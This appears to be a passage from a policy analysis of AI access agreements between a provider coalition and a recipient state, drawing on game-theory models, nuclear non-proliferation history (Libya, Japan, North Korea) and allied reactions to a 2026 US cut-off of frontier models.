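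A discovery that only the leader holds gives the leader its full value in every later period. Once both countries hold it, each gets half that value. The country that reaches transformative AI first receives an extra benefit in every period from then on, while the other suffers a loss.

Without an agreement, the two countries race until one wins or the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing and never cooperate again, a rule game theorists call a *grim trigger*.

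When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap makes agreement easier, because a laggard with no hope of winning has little to give up. When they are worth more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and agreement requires a middling gap. This is because a laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

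The example assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and a 40 percent chance that a period's research produces a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of bringing transformative AI. In every period after that, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4. Each country's research also lowers both countries' payoffs by 0.25 a period because of expected accidents.

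| Laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Its chance of winning an open race | What the laggard prefers | What the leader prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | To race | To share |
| 2 | 24% | To keep the agreement | To share |
| 3 | 17% | To keep the agreement | To stop sharing |

The chances of winning follow from the model's rules if both countries research in every period. They keep falling as the gap grows beyond three, and the leader still prefers not to share.

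The leader is tempted to withhold a discovery because doing so keeps 0.45 a period from going to the laggard, which is worth about 8.6 today. To deter the leader, the laggard's threat has to outweigh that gain. For either country, winning rather than losing is worth 5 in every period after the breakthrough, or about 100 in total when it arrives. Even a small chance of being overtaken can therefore deter the leader, but at a gap of three the chance is too small and too distant to do so.

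Lower stakes make agreement impossible in this example. If losing lowers a side's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard will accept the agreement however large or small the gap, but the leader will never share because it no longer fears the race enough. A great power that could tolerate second place might therefore be a less reliable provider than one that dreaded it.

Stafford and Trager find that the agreement is still possible without monitoring, though for a narrower range of values. They show this in two extensions of the model, one where the laggard can do research in secret and another where the leader can hide its discoveries and shares one on a fixed schedule. Secret research tempts the laggard least when transformative AI is far away or accidents are likely, because the laggard would pay for years of work whose results it could have had from the leader for free.

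### Why cash payments unravel

The leader could keep all its discoveries and pay the laggard not to do research. But the gap then grows with every discovery the leader makes. Suppose the laggard would give up racing for good if it fell ten discoveries behind. At a gap of ten, the leader can stop paying without consequence. At nine, the laggard sees that the payments will end with the leader's next discovery, so it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, back to the start, so the two never reach an agreement.

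The unravelling depends on discoveries coming quickly. If they are rare, a laggard with nine discoveries might collect payments for many years before making the tenth, so the agreement can hold. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only cash works. Shared technology does better when ordinary discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is a long way off. A lump sum fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

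Stafford and Trager mention hosted model access only in a footnote, as another way to compensate the laggard. Hosted access has the same weakness as cash, because Maravia's hospitals would use the coalition's model without Maravia's engineers learning to build one, and each new generation of the model would leave them further behind. Most proposed AI bargains rely on this type of benefit.

Sharing knowledge would solve that problem, but it would also keep Maravia able to build a forbidden model quickly. A coalition that wants to prevent breakout for safety reasons would be reluctant to help Maravia keep that ability, since a shorter secret project is harder to deter.

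The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for the model. According to Stafford and Trager, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 on a treaty to stop the spread of weapons technology. Other states, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, refused to accept it without something in return, so the superpowers added the promises about civilian technology. Many members have kept the ability to build nuclear weapons. A 2004 United Nations report counted at least 40 countries that could do so at fairly short notice if the treaty's constraints no longer applied.

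But the historian Dane Swango, whom they cite, argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also helped some countries outside it. The small budget of the IAEA's assistance programme fits his view. Countries close to building a bomb could get a promise written into the treaty, but this did not guarantee them large benefits afterwards.

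### What the model leaves out

The laggard in this model never gets lasting assurance. In the numerical case, the leader has a 4 percent chance of reaching transformative AI in each period of cooperation, so the agreement lasts 25 periods on average. After that, the laggard loses 4 every period, permanently, and cannot prevent it. It accepts the agreement because racing would be worse. A government that expected the winner to dominate it might be less willing to accept these terms.

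The model also has only two countries, and neither can attack or sabotage the other. A leader with those options might destroy the laggard's programme rather than share with the laggard. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) examine part of this problem in a model where a leader can transfer dual-use technology to a laggard and both can spend on arms. Stafford and Trager also assume that countries choose only whether to research, not how much to spend or how careful to be.

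A newer paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), does model countries or companies as choosing their speed. It models two firms that could slow down without government intervention, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In one arrangement, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Neither firm pays the other. The follower doesn't have to rely on a promise of future benefits because it never gives up its programme, but only the leader holds back.

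### Libya

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. Early in the talks, the Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, but the two governments replied that Libya had to disarm first. Pauly reports that Muammar Qaddafi feared a trap in which he would surrender his only deterrent and the West would then refuse to restore relations.

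The talks advanced when the United States and Britain paid more attention to this fear. They had already separated their demands. The United Nations suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya handed over the suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, while American sanctions remained tied to weapons. In October 2003 the two governments seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya and told the Libyans but not the public. Qaddafi's son Seif later said that this discretion had reassured his father.

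American troops captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December, when the deal was almost complete. Qaddafi then hesitated and asked for assurances that he would not be next, and he returned to the deal only after Tony Blair telephoned him. His hesitation is good evidence for the assurance dilemma, because the capture should have hurried him if fear were his only motive. However, most of the evidence comes from American and British participants, who had an interest in presenting their diplomacy well.

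On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear programme, chemical weapons and longer-range missiles, and admit inspectors. By September 2004, all the equipment and material it had bought from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had left the country. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In June 2006, Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other, but the United States put no such promise in writing.

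In March 2011, American, British and French forces began bombing Qaddafi's troops, who were fighting an uprising. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October. Britain broke its written promise by joining the bombing, and Pauly counts the American role as a broken assurance too in the book's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*.

The obvious objection is that the 2011 attack on Libya had nothing to do with the nuclear deal. Western governments feared that Qaddafi was about to massacre civilians and were not punishing him for having disarmed. Officials' memoirs and interviews support this, suggesting that the 2003 bargain hardly came up in the American debate, except when a few junior staff worried that an attack might convince Iran and others that they needed nuclear weapons. William Burns, a senior diplomat who had negotiated with Libya, wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the deal on terrorism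 and nuclear weapons.

The objection shows that the United States did not act in bad faith, but it does little to reassure a future recipient. Maravia cares about how likely it is to lose its benefits while complying, whatever the provider's motive. Officials who deliberately broke a promise would at least have weighed the cost to their country's reputation, but in 2011 nearly everyone in the room seems to have forgotten the promise and so not considered that cost.

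It is also uncertain whether keeping the programme would have saved Qaddafi. Libya's leaders believed in 2003 that they were a few years from a bomb, but its scientists had struggled for decades, and some historians doubt that they would ever have succeeded. Libya certainly lost something to bargain with, though, because after 2004 it had no programme it could threaten to resume.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called the attack "a serious lesson" in the need for strong self-defence, Deccan Herald reported. Daily NK quotes the ministry as also describing Libya's disarmament as a trick to disarm a country before attacking it. Hours before the ministry spoke, 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that any official in Pyongyang who favoured a deal would now keep quiet. Kim Jong Un has since referred to a lesson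 from "the Middle Eastern countries", according to the Wilson Center's *North Korea's Lesson from Gaddafi*.

These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before Qaddafi fell, so Libya's example gave it a better argument for a policy it had already chosen. Iran also watched Qaddafi fall, yet it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Pauly attributes this to American negotiators' efforts at assurance, which included separating nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. Libya's example evidently did not make agreement impossible, but the American exit from the Iran deal in 2018 gave later recipients a second reason for doubt.

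### Making the provider's promise harder to break

The provider could put money in *escrow*, depositing it with a neutral institution that would pay it to Maravia if the provider stopped the benefits without good cause. In the earlier example, the coalition would save 1.2 a year by reneging, which is worth 12 today at a discount factor of 0.9. A deposit slightly above 12 would remove that motive. Compensating Maravia would take a much larger deposit. If a cut-off costs it 45 a year and rebuilding its own programme takes four years, the loss comes to about 155, or a year and a half of its income before the deal.

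Escrow would have helped Pakistan, which had begun paying for F-16 fighters that the United States withheld in 1990. It works best against a provider that would stop the benefits to save money. A government that stops them during a war or a domestic crisis may regard the deposit as a minor expense, and one that has gained a decisive advantage could ignore the institution holding the deposit. The deposit should also go back to the provider if Maravia cheated, so someone must rule on whether it did.

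Several providers could offer better protection than one. Suppose two suppliers each have a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in any year, for unrelated reasons, and Maravia can always replace one before the other leaves. The yearly chance of losing everything falls to 1 percent, and the benefits are worth 9.2 today instead of 5.3. But the reasons must be unrelated, and two American companies would have to obey the same order from Washington. A European cloud company running on American chips might have to as well.

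A second supplier can also keep supplying a recipient that deserves to be cut off, as when France's fuel for Tarapur let India avoid opening all its nuclear sites to inspection. The suppliers would have to agree to act together after a proven breach and independently in every other case. A government would then have to keep supplying a recipient even when an allied supplier had quarrelled with it.

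If Maravia had assets of its own, it would not have to rely on anyone's future decisions. The coalition could hand over the weights of an older model that is good enough for hospital work but of little use in a forbidden project. If this preserved 15 of the 45 a year that Maravia would otherwise lose, its hospitals would be safer and the coalition's leverage would fall to 30. The protection fades as the model ages, so the coalition would have to supply a newer one every few years, and Maravia would again depend on the coalition's goodwill. Chips last longer and have more uses, but Maravia could also use them in a breakout.

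Maravia could also pause its AI programme without dismantling it. It might keep its engineers employed on permitted work and its chips in a sealed building under inspection, ready to restart if the coalition broke its word. Maravia would then keep the threat that Libya gave up, but it could also break out faster. If a breakout takes only two years instead of four, the threat of withdrawal will deter Maravia less unless the pause makes it much more confident that the benefits will last. In the basic case, with a 10 percent yearly risk of an undeserved cut-off, the threshold was 10.9. Pausing raises it to 13.1 if the risk falls to 2 percent, but lowers it to 10.1 if the risk falls only to 5 percent. The pause improves deterrence only if the coalition's fear of a restart brings the risk below about 4 percent.

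How long that fear lasts depends on whether the provider also pauses. If the coalition keeps improving its own models, a team that has paused for five years may be too far behind to worry anyone, just as a gap of three is too wide to worry the leader in Stafford and Trager's model. If both sides pause, the team becomes more of a worry, because the time it needs to catch up shrinks, as in the example from Gan. A preserved programme therefore protects a recipient much better when its provider has also stopped.

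A ratified treaty would bind the provider's later governments more firmly than a president's promise. In the United States, ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so it would show Maravia that both parties supported the bargain when it began. The nuclear deal with Iran never had such a vote. But the United States ended even its ratified defence treaty with Taiwan by giving a year's notice, as the treaty allowed. Congress can also pass a conflicting law, as it did in 1978 when it put the thirty-year fuel commitment to India in doubt.

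The notice period may be worth more to Maravia than the ratification. A year's warning would be little help if Maravia needed four years to rebuild its programme. But if it has kept a paused programme that it can restart within a year, its own work could be running again by the day the benefits stop, and the provider would gain nothing from surprise.

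## How recipients hedge against withdrawal

A recipient that doubts its provider can *hedge* by keeping alternatives ready in case the benefits stop. For example, Maravia might keep a second-best model on its own servers and pay a few engineers to maintain it. Hedging protects the recipient equally well whether or not it deserves to be cut off.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Suppose the coalition's benefits are worth 10 a year to Maravia, a fallback would supply 6, and keeping the fallback ready costs 1 a year. If an undeserved cut-off lasts one year and has a yearly chance s of happening, the fallback saves Maravia 6s a year on average, so it is worth keeping when s is above one in six.

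Once the fallback exists, Maravia loses 4 instead of 10 from a cut-off. In the basic case, the largest W that the threat can deter falls in the same proportion, from 275 to 110. The coalition would have to raise the benefits to 16 a year to regain its old leverage.

The provider could also try to convince Maravia that the risk is small, but this works better before Maravia has built a fallback. Suppose the fallback costs 5 to build and 0.5 a year to maintain. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total is equivalent to 1 a year, so Maravia still builds only if it expects the risk to stay above one in six. Once the fallback is built, only the maintenance cost matters, and Maravia will keep it until the risk drops below one in twelve. One frightening year can therefore lead Maravia to build a fallback that reduces the provider's leverage for a long time.

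A ban on hedging might keep governments from joining, and the threat of withdrawal can only deter members. If Maravia puts the risk of withdrawal at 30 percent, membership is worth 7 a year without a fallback and 7.8 with one. A government that could get 7.5 from its own AI programme would sign only if it were allowed to hedge.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1960s, many people predicted that dozens of countries would soon have nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite explains why this did not happen. Many governments stopped short of building a bomb or reversed course, and some chose what he calls nuclear hedging, a strategy between pursuing a bomb and giving up the means to build one. He gives most of the credit to the United States for encouraging restraint, but warns that some of these governments might abandon it.

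Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, distinguish hedging from latency and threshold status by a state's intent and by how long it would need to build a weapon. They use "latency" only for capability that builds up as a by-product of peaceful work, in a state that has no plan for a weapon and is more than two years from having one. A hedging state creates the option on purpose and stays more than about six months from a device. A threshold state could have a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one.

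Hedgers also differ in what would change their minds. The political scientist Vipin Narang classes Japan and Germany as "insurance hedgers", which worry that the United States will abandon them. A "hard hedger" has no such protector and is waiting only for agreement at home, according to the Arms Control Association's review of his book, *Seeking the Bomb*. A provider's promises can reassure an insurance hedger but are of much less use to a hard one.

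Japan has hedged openly. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) quotes a 1969 foreign ministry study that advised keeping the "economic and technical potential" to make nuclear weapons whether or not Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after the United States had given it much more freedom to reprocess nuclear fuel. By the end of 2011 it owned 44.3 tonnes of separated plutonium, 9.3 tonnes of it in Japan and the rest in France and Britain.

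Takuya Kubo, a senior Japanese defence official, wrote in 1971 that if Japan could build nuclear weapons at any time, the United States would worry about proliferation and want to preserve the alliance. He thought the weapons themselves would be of little military use to such a small and crowded country. American leaders renewed their promise to defend Japan in 1965, in 2006, and after North Korea's tests in 2009 and 2013. They had other reasons to reassure an ally at those moments, so Japan's hedge may only partly explain these promises.

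Analysts disagree about how quickly Japan could build a nuclear weapon. Samuels and Schoff found estimates ranging from under six months to at least a decade. The estimates vary partly because some are for a single bomb and others are for an arsenal that could survive an attack. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably build a weapon within months.

In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) asks at what stage a nuclear programme is most useful for bargaining. A government with little nuclear technology cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb. One that has almost built a bomb can easily make the threat, but has trouble convincing others that it will stop in return for a concession. Volpe finds a "sweet spot" between the two, around the point where a country can produce its own enriched uranium or plutonium. Japan used its nuclear programme to press for the return of Okinawa, and North Korea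 used its own to demand energy aid. Other attempts failed or provoked a damaging backlash.

The equivalent in AI might be a large data centre and a team that has already trained a big model. Maravia could threaten very little if it had only subscriptions, but if it were three weeks from completing a forbidden training run, the coalition might choose to sabotage the run rather than improve its offer.

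### Insurance, bargaining chip or preparation

A sealed hall of chips could keep Maravia's hospitals running after a cut-off, help its government negotiate better terms, or shorten a secret training project. Inspectors can count the chips but cannot tell which use the government intends, and its ministers may disagree or change their minds. Pakistan built a nuclear weapon even though, according to Volpe, US State Department officials thought in June 1979 that it wanted nuclear technology partly for bargaining leverage and might stop short of a weapon if offered enough in return.

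Levite and Dalton consider a ban on nuclear threshold status politically, legally and technically infeasible. They would instead require countries near the threshold to be more transparent, and have suppliers and other governments demand credible reassurances that these countries will go no further. Japan accepted something similar in 1998, when it signed an agreement giving the IAEA wider inspection rights.

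An AI agreement could set tighter limits, because running an old model takes far less computing power than training a new one. The 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. A reserve of 1,000 would need about 290 days, so monthly inspections would give inspectors nine or ten chances to detect the run. The agreement could also require Maravia to use only models below an agreed level of capability and to divide its reserve between buildings without fast connections to each other, which would make a single large training run harder.

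Such limits would have to leave enough chips for the hospitals. If Maravia needed 5,000 chips to replace the hosted model, a forbidden run on the same chips would take 58 days. Storing some of them abroad would add delay, as storing Japanese plutonium in Europe presumably does, but Maravia would then depend on another country it distrusted, which could refuse to hand them over.

### The forms an AI hedge can take

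The policy writer Anton Leicht identifies three dangers for countries that import AI. Suppliers may gradually raise prices or offer weaker models. They may divert scarce computing power to higher-priority customers or projects. In the worst case, they may cut off access altogether. A fallback that works against one danger may be useless against another.

Portable software is cheap and protects mainly against bad commercial terms. If a Maravian hospital writes its scheduling system to work with several companies' models, it can switch when one company doubles its prices. Switching won't help if a government withdraws access and all of those companies must obey it.

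Stored chips help only if there is a model to run on them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others jointly buy and maintain reserves of advanced chips. But Leicht points out that nobody can stockpile AI capability itself, and a reserve of chips and models would fall further behind the frontier with every release.

Domestic data centres and models cost far more and often still depend on American suppliers. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a project to build models for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the United States could hinder it by withholding the chips or, later, their replacements. South Korea's government is supporting several national developers. The government counted eight notable models from South Korea in 2025, compared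 with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

Leicht thinks a country that built its whole AI industry to survive a cut-off would go bankrupt before one came. He prefers a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, that several allies could share as a fallback. He also warns that governments tend to protect national developers by making public offices and companies use their inferior products. The fallback then costs much more than its upkeep, even in years without a cut-off.

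All of these alternatives require people who can install, adapt and repair AI systems. Maravia would have to keep paying such people even while it relied mostly on the hosted model. A secret project would recruit the same people. An agreement can limit how many chips Maravia holds and require its engineers to declare what they are working on, but it cannot limit what they know.

### Open-weight models and the remaining gap

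*Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, offer the largest fallback for the least money. Maravia can keep a copy on its own machines, where neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off.

The best-known of these models come from China and are not far behind the American frontier. A US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Reiners (2026) calls such models comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. Both assessments can be right, since many tasks do not need the newest model.

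Cyber defence is an exception, because attackers may have newer tools. Leicht argues that a country accepts a serious security risk if its AI is weaker than its adversaries'. In early June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency obtained access to Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Chinese models can do most of what Anthropic's less powerful Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

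This difference affects where the provider's leverage lies, and a good fallback for civilians means that a humanitarian exemption gives up much less of it. Suppose Maravia gets 10 a year in benefits, 7 from hospitals and offices and 3 from cyber defence. An open-weight model might replace 5.6 of the 7 but only 0.4 of the 3. The coalition's leverage would then be 4, with 2.6 of it in cyber defence. Exempting hospitals and offices from a cut-off would reduce that leverage by only 1.4, compared with 7 if there were no open-weight model.

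The supply of new open-weight models is not guaranteed either. In August, The Jerusalem Post (2026) carried a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models. With such limits in place, Maravia would keep the copies it had downloaded, but they would fall further behind the frontier.

### What American allies did after June 2026

In June 2026, an American order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The shutdown gave allied governments a chance to reconsider their own fallbacks. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days later.

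France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he pleaded with the United States not to keep advanced AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

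Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was milder, praising American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly and saying both sides would benefit if Europe used the best ones. Aidan Gomez, whose Canadian company Cohere would be a natural candidate to build the second most capable AI, told the leaders that their countries should produce it as well as the most capable one.

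The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Macron expected progress within weeks. Reiners writes that by October, American controls on frontier models had only tightened.

The EU also asked directly for a guarantee. Its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington in late June to sign the declaration of *Pax Silica*, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. According to Reiners, Viola's main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he returned without even an informal promise. France had dropped its objections to joining only after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips.

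Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that talks were continuing, with an EU delegation in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models. An EU representative said that European legislation was not up for negotiation. Omran Sharaf, a senior foreign ministry official from the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help design the controls instead of having them imposed. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), he had described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", which fairly describes hedging from inside an alliance.

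### How much of the money was new

Europe had plans for more independence in AI before the June order, and most of the money announced afterwards belongs to them.

| Step | Date | New after the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI, an EU plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres ("gigafactories") | February 2025 | No |
| European Commission's package of measures to support European AI, cloud and chip companies | Early June 2026 | No |
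| Macron's promise of more funding for French AI | 17 June 2026 | Yes, but he gave no amount |
| EU tender for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money | 30 July 2026 | No, it carries out the 2025 plan |

Brookings describes the July tender as a reduction in the public commitment over 18 months. That comparison is rough because the €20 billion in the original plan was a goal rather than a budget, but it does not show Europe spending more because of the cut-off. The EU hopes that private investors will add at least €20 billion to the tender. The combined €30 billion would be about 5 percent of the $700 billion or more that five American technology companies may spend in 2026.

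Some governments were also replacing American software. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would drop the American data-analysis company Palantir for a French supplier, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart made a similar change. The German Marshall Fund sees these decisions as signs that Europe will move its national security data to European systems while businesses keep using American ones. The June order probably did not cause either decision, because agencies take a long time to choose suppliers for such sensitive work.

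The clearest effect so far has been on what governments ask for and whom they talk to. Reiners reports that the EU and Canada are looking to cooperate more closely, to bargain with the United States and to explore alternatives to American AI. It may be too early to see the effect on spending, since public budgets change slowly.

### Was the fear justified?

Brookings regards the risk of dependence as real and cites two examples besides the June order. In 2025 the United States required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then dropped the requirement. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries build with American technology. Brookings argues that a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may remain sovereign in law while losing practical control over its defence, health care and industry.

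Reiners thinks Europeans overreacted. He says American officials were responding hastily to an alleged "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and used export controls because they had no other tool. In his view, a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to stop serving customers. Leicht makes a similar point, comparing a complete cut-off to a nuclear option because it would ruin both the exporting country's credibility and the exporting companies' business.

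Reiners is persuasive about the motive, but the case for a fallback depends on how often access stops and for how long. As with Libya, a recipient can suffer from a decision unrelated to its conduct. A hasty administration may be harder to plan for than one that uses cut-offs as pressure, because a recipient cannot prevent a mistaken cut-off by giving in to a demand.

The length of the June cut-off supports Reiners more strongly, since Fable 5 was back after 19 days. If Maravia lost all its benefits for 19 days, the fallback in the earlier example would save it about 0.3, less than a third of what the fallback costs each year. Even if that happened every year, the fallback would not be worth the expense unless Maravia also feared a much longer interruption.

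A cheaper fallback is easier to justify. Suppose portable software and a downloaded model cost 0.1 a year and would supply 4 during a year-long cut-off. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such a cut-off is above one in forty. Governments therefore have good reason to hedge even if they reject the most alarming reading of June, and these measures alone would reduce the provider's leverage from 10 to 6.

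### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

A provider can respond to hedging by asking recipients to give up their other suppliers. The United States launched Pax Silica in 2025, and about two dozen countries have signed its non-binding declaration. Signatories get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 29 founding members and promotes Chinese open-weight technology. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, joined both.

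In August, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a broader American statement on AI in June. According to the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether or when officials would send it. The State Department declined to comment.

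The draft did not name China. Brookings notes that the draft's wording could also cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea without Chinese involvement. If so, American officials would be discouraging the fallbacks their allies trust most, along with the Chinese ones they have better reason to oppose.

In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi and Yin (2026, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*) quoted observers who called the reported letter coercive and presented China's approach as the open alternative. The American political analyst Ian Bremmer supports Pax Silica but doubts that it should force a choice between the United States and China. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he asks why governments would bet on President Trump's policies when those policies might not last.

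A coalition that wants a recipient to give up its fallback can use the model to estimate how much to offer. If Maravia thinks the yearly risk of a cut-off is 30 percent, its fallback is worth 1.8 a year and costs 1, so giving it up would leave Maravia 0.8 a year worse off. The coalition could pay Maravia at least that much, or reduce the risk to one in six, where the fallback is worth no more than it costs. The draft letter, as reported, asked for commitment without offering to guarantee access in return.

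Exclusive membership would also leave partners with their most important fallback, because a country can download a Chinese model without joining the Chinese-led organisation. The United States could press its partners to keep such models out of government systems, but it cannot recall the copies they already hold.

Recipients have some leverage of their own. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea supply machines, optics, materials and memory chips that the American AI industry needs. Leicht wants middle powers to use these positions aggressively when they negotiate access, while Brookings advises against using them to apply pressure because that would invite a confrontation. Mutual dependence would make any cut-off more harmful to the United States, whether or not the recipient deserved it. A provider that relied on Maravia for an essential part might therefore hesitate to punish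 a real breakout.

Reiners recommends that the United States guarantee its allies access to American AI. A believable guarantee would give allies less reason to build alternatives, especially if it came before they had paid for them. The Trump administration accepted a commercial version of this argument in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia's chip sales to China, reasoning that tight limits would only hand the market to Huawei.

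## Ordering benefits and restraint step by step

Even a believable guarantee doesn't settle who acts first. If Maravia scraps its data centre before the benefits arrive, the coalition can withhold them and still gain from Maravia's restraint. If the coalition delivers first, Maravia can take the benefits and keep training. Each side would rather wait for the other, so a deal both want may never start.

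### Small steps and the last tranche

Suppose the coalition pays Maravia in ten tranches, each worth 10. After each tranche, Maravia takes a step that costs it 6, such as shutting down another hall of chips. If the coalition paid everything at once, Maravia could collect 100 and then skip all ten steps, saving 60. With ten rounds, the coalition never risks more than one tranche. If Maravia had to act first in each round, it would risk 6 at a time rather than 60.

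This fails if both sides know which payment is the last. Once Maravia has the tenth payment, it has nothing more to gain, so it keeps the 10 and skips the last step. The coalition expects this and withholds the tenth payment. The ninth is now the last, so the same reasoning applies to it, and so on back to the first. Cash payments break down in the same way in Stafford and Trager's model.

If neither side knows of a last tranche, Maravia saves 6 now by skipping a step but loses a net 4 in every later round. That loss is worth 4d/(1 − d) today, where d is Maravia's discount factor. Maravia continues if this is at least 6, which means d must be at least 0.6.

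The size of the steps does not affect this condition, because halving both the tranche and its matching step halves both the temptation to cheat and the loss from cheating. More frequent rounds make the condition easier to meet. A government that values next year's benefits at half of today's would cheat in a yearly exchange. If the rounds came every six months, its discount factor per round would be about 0.71, and it would continue the exchange.

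Doubt that the provider will continue has the same effect as impatience. With a discount factor of 0.9, Maravia continues only if it thinks the coalition has at most a one-in-three chance of stopping before the next tranche.

Negotiators can also end the deal with an arrangement that both sides want to keep. Suppose that after the tenth round Maravia and the coalition trade normally, and the trade is worth 1 a year to Maravia. The trade from the following year onwards is worth 9 today, more than the 6 Maravia would save by skipping the last step. The coalition would have to be willing to give up its own profits from the trade if Maravia cheated.

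### The Agreed Framework, 1994 to 2003

On 21 October 1994, a few months after leaving the IAEA, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea would freeze its small reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon (spelled "Nyongbyon" in IAEA reports) and stop building two larger reactors. In return, an international consortium called KEDO would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs.

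The negotiators left the hardest steps until late. North Korea did not have to let inspectors investigate its past plutonium production until KEDO had finished a "significant portion" of the reactor project. Its spent fuel would leave the country only when key nuclear parts began to arrive, and it would dismantle its old plants before KEDO completed the second reactor.

North Korea's most valuable concessions therefore depended on a construction project that ran late. The first reactor was due in 2003, but KEDO did not pour concrete for it until August 2002, and the reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008. The inspectors expected to need three or four years, so the United States wanted them to start early. North Korea had not agreed to that.

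By then, North Korea was also cheating. The CIA concluded in 2002 that North Korea had started a secret uranium enrichment programme about two years earlier. American officials said the North Koreans had admitted this at a meeting that October. KEDO stopped its oil shipments in November. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen plants. It expelled the inspectors on 31 December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003.

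38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018) blames the American response. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for" to destroy the agreement. The enrichment plant was still years from operating, and North Korea offered to discuss it in October, but the American envoy had orders not to pursue the offer. Ending the deal let North Korea go back to plutonium, which it could produce much sooner. This is a strong criticism of how the United States responded, but if the oil shipments had continued, North Korea would have learned that it could cheat without penalty.

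The step-by-step design limited the losses. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2010) reports that the United States had spent about $400 million on energy aid, and North Korea never got the reactors it had been promised. In return, the freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, estimated that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003, a figure that presumably includes plutonium from the larger reactors. But North Korea's spent fuel was still in the country, and the CIA thought the fuel held enough plutonium for several weapons.

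### Action for action, 2005 to 2008

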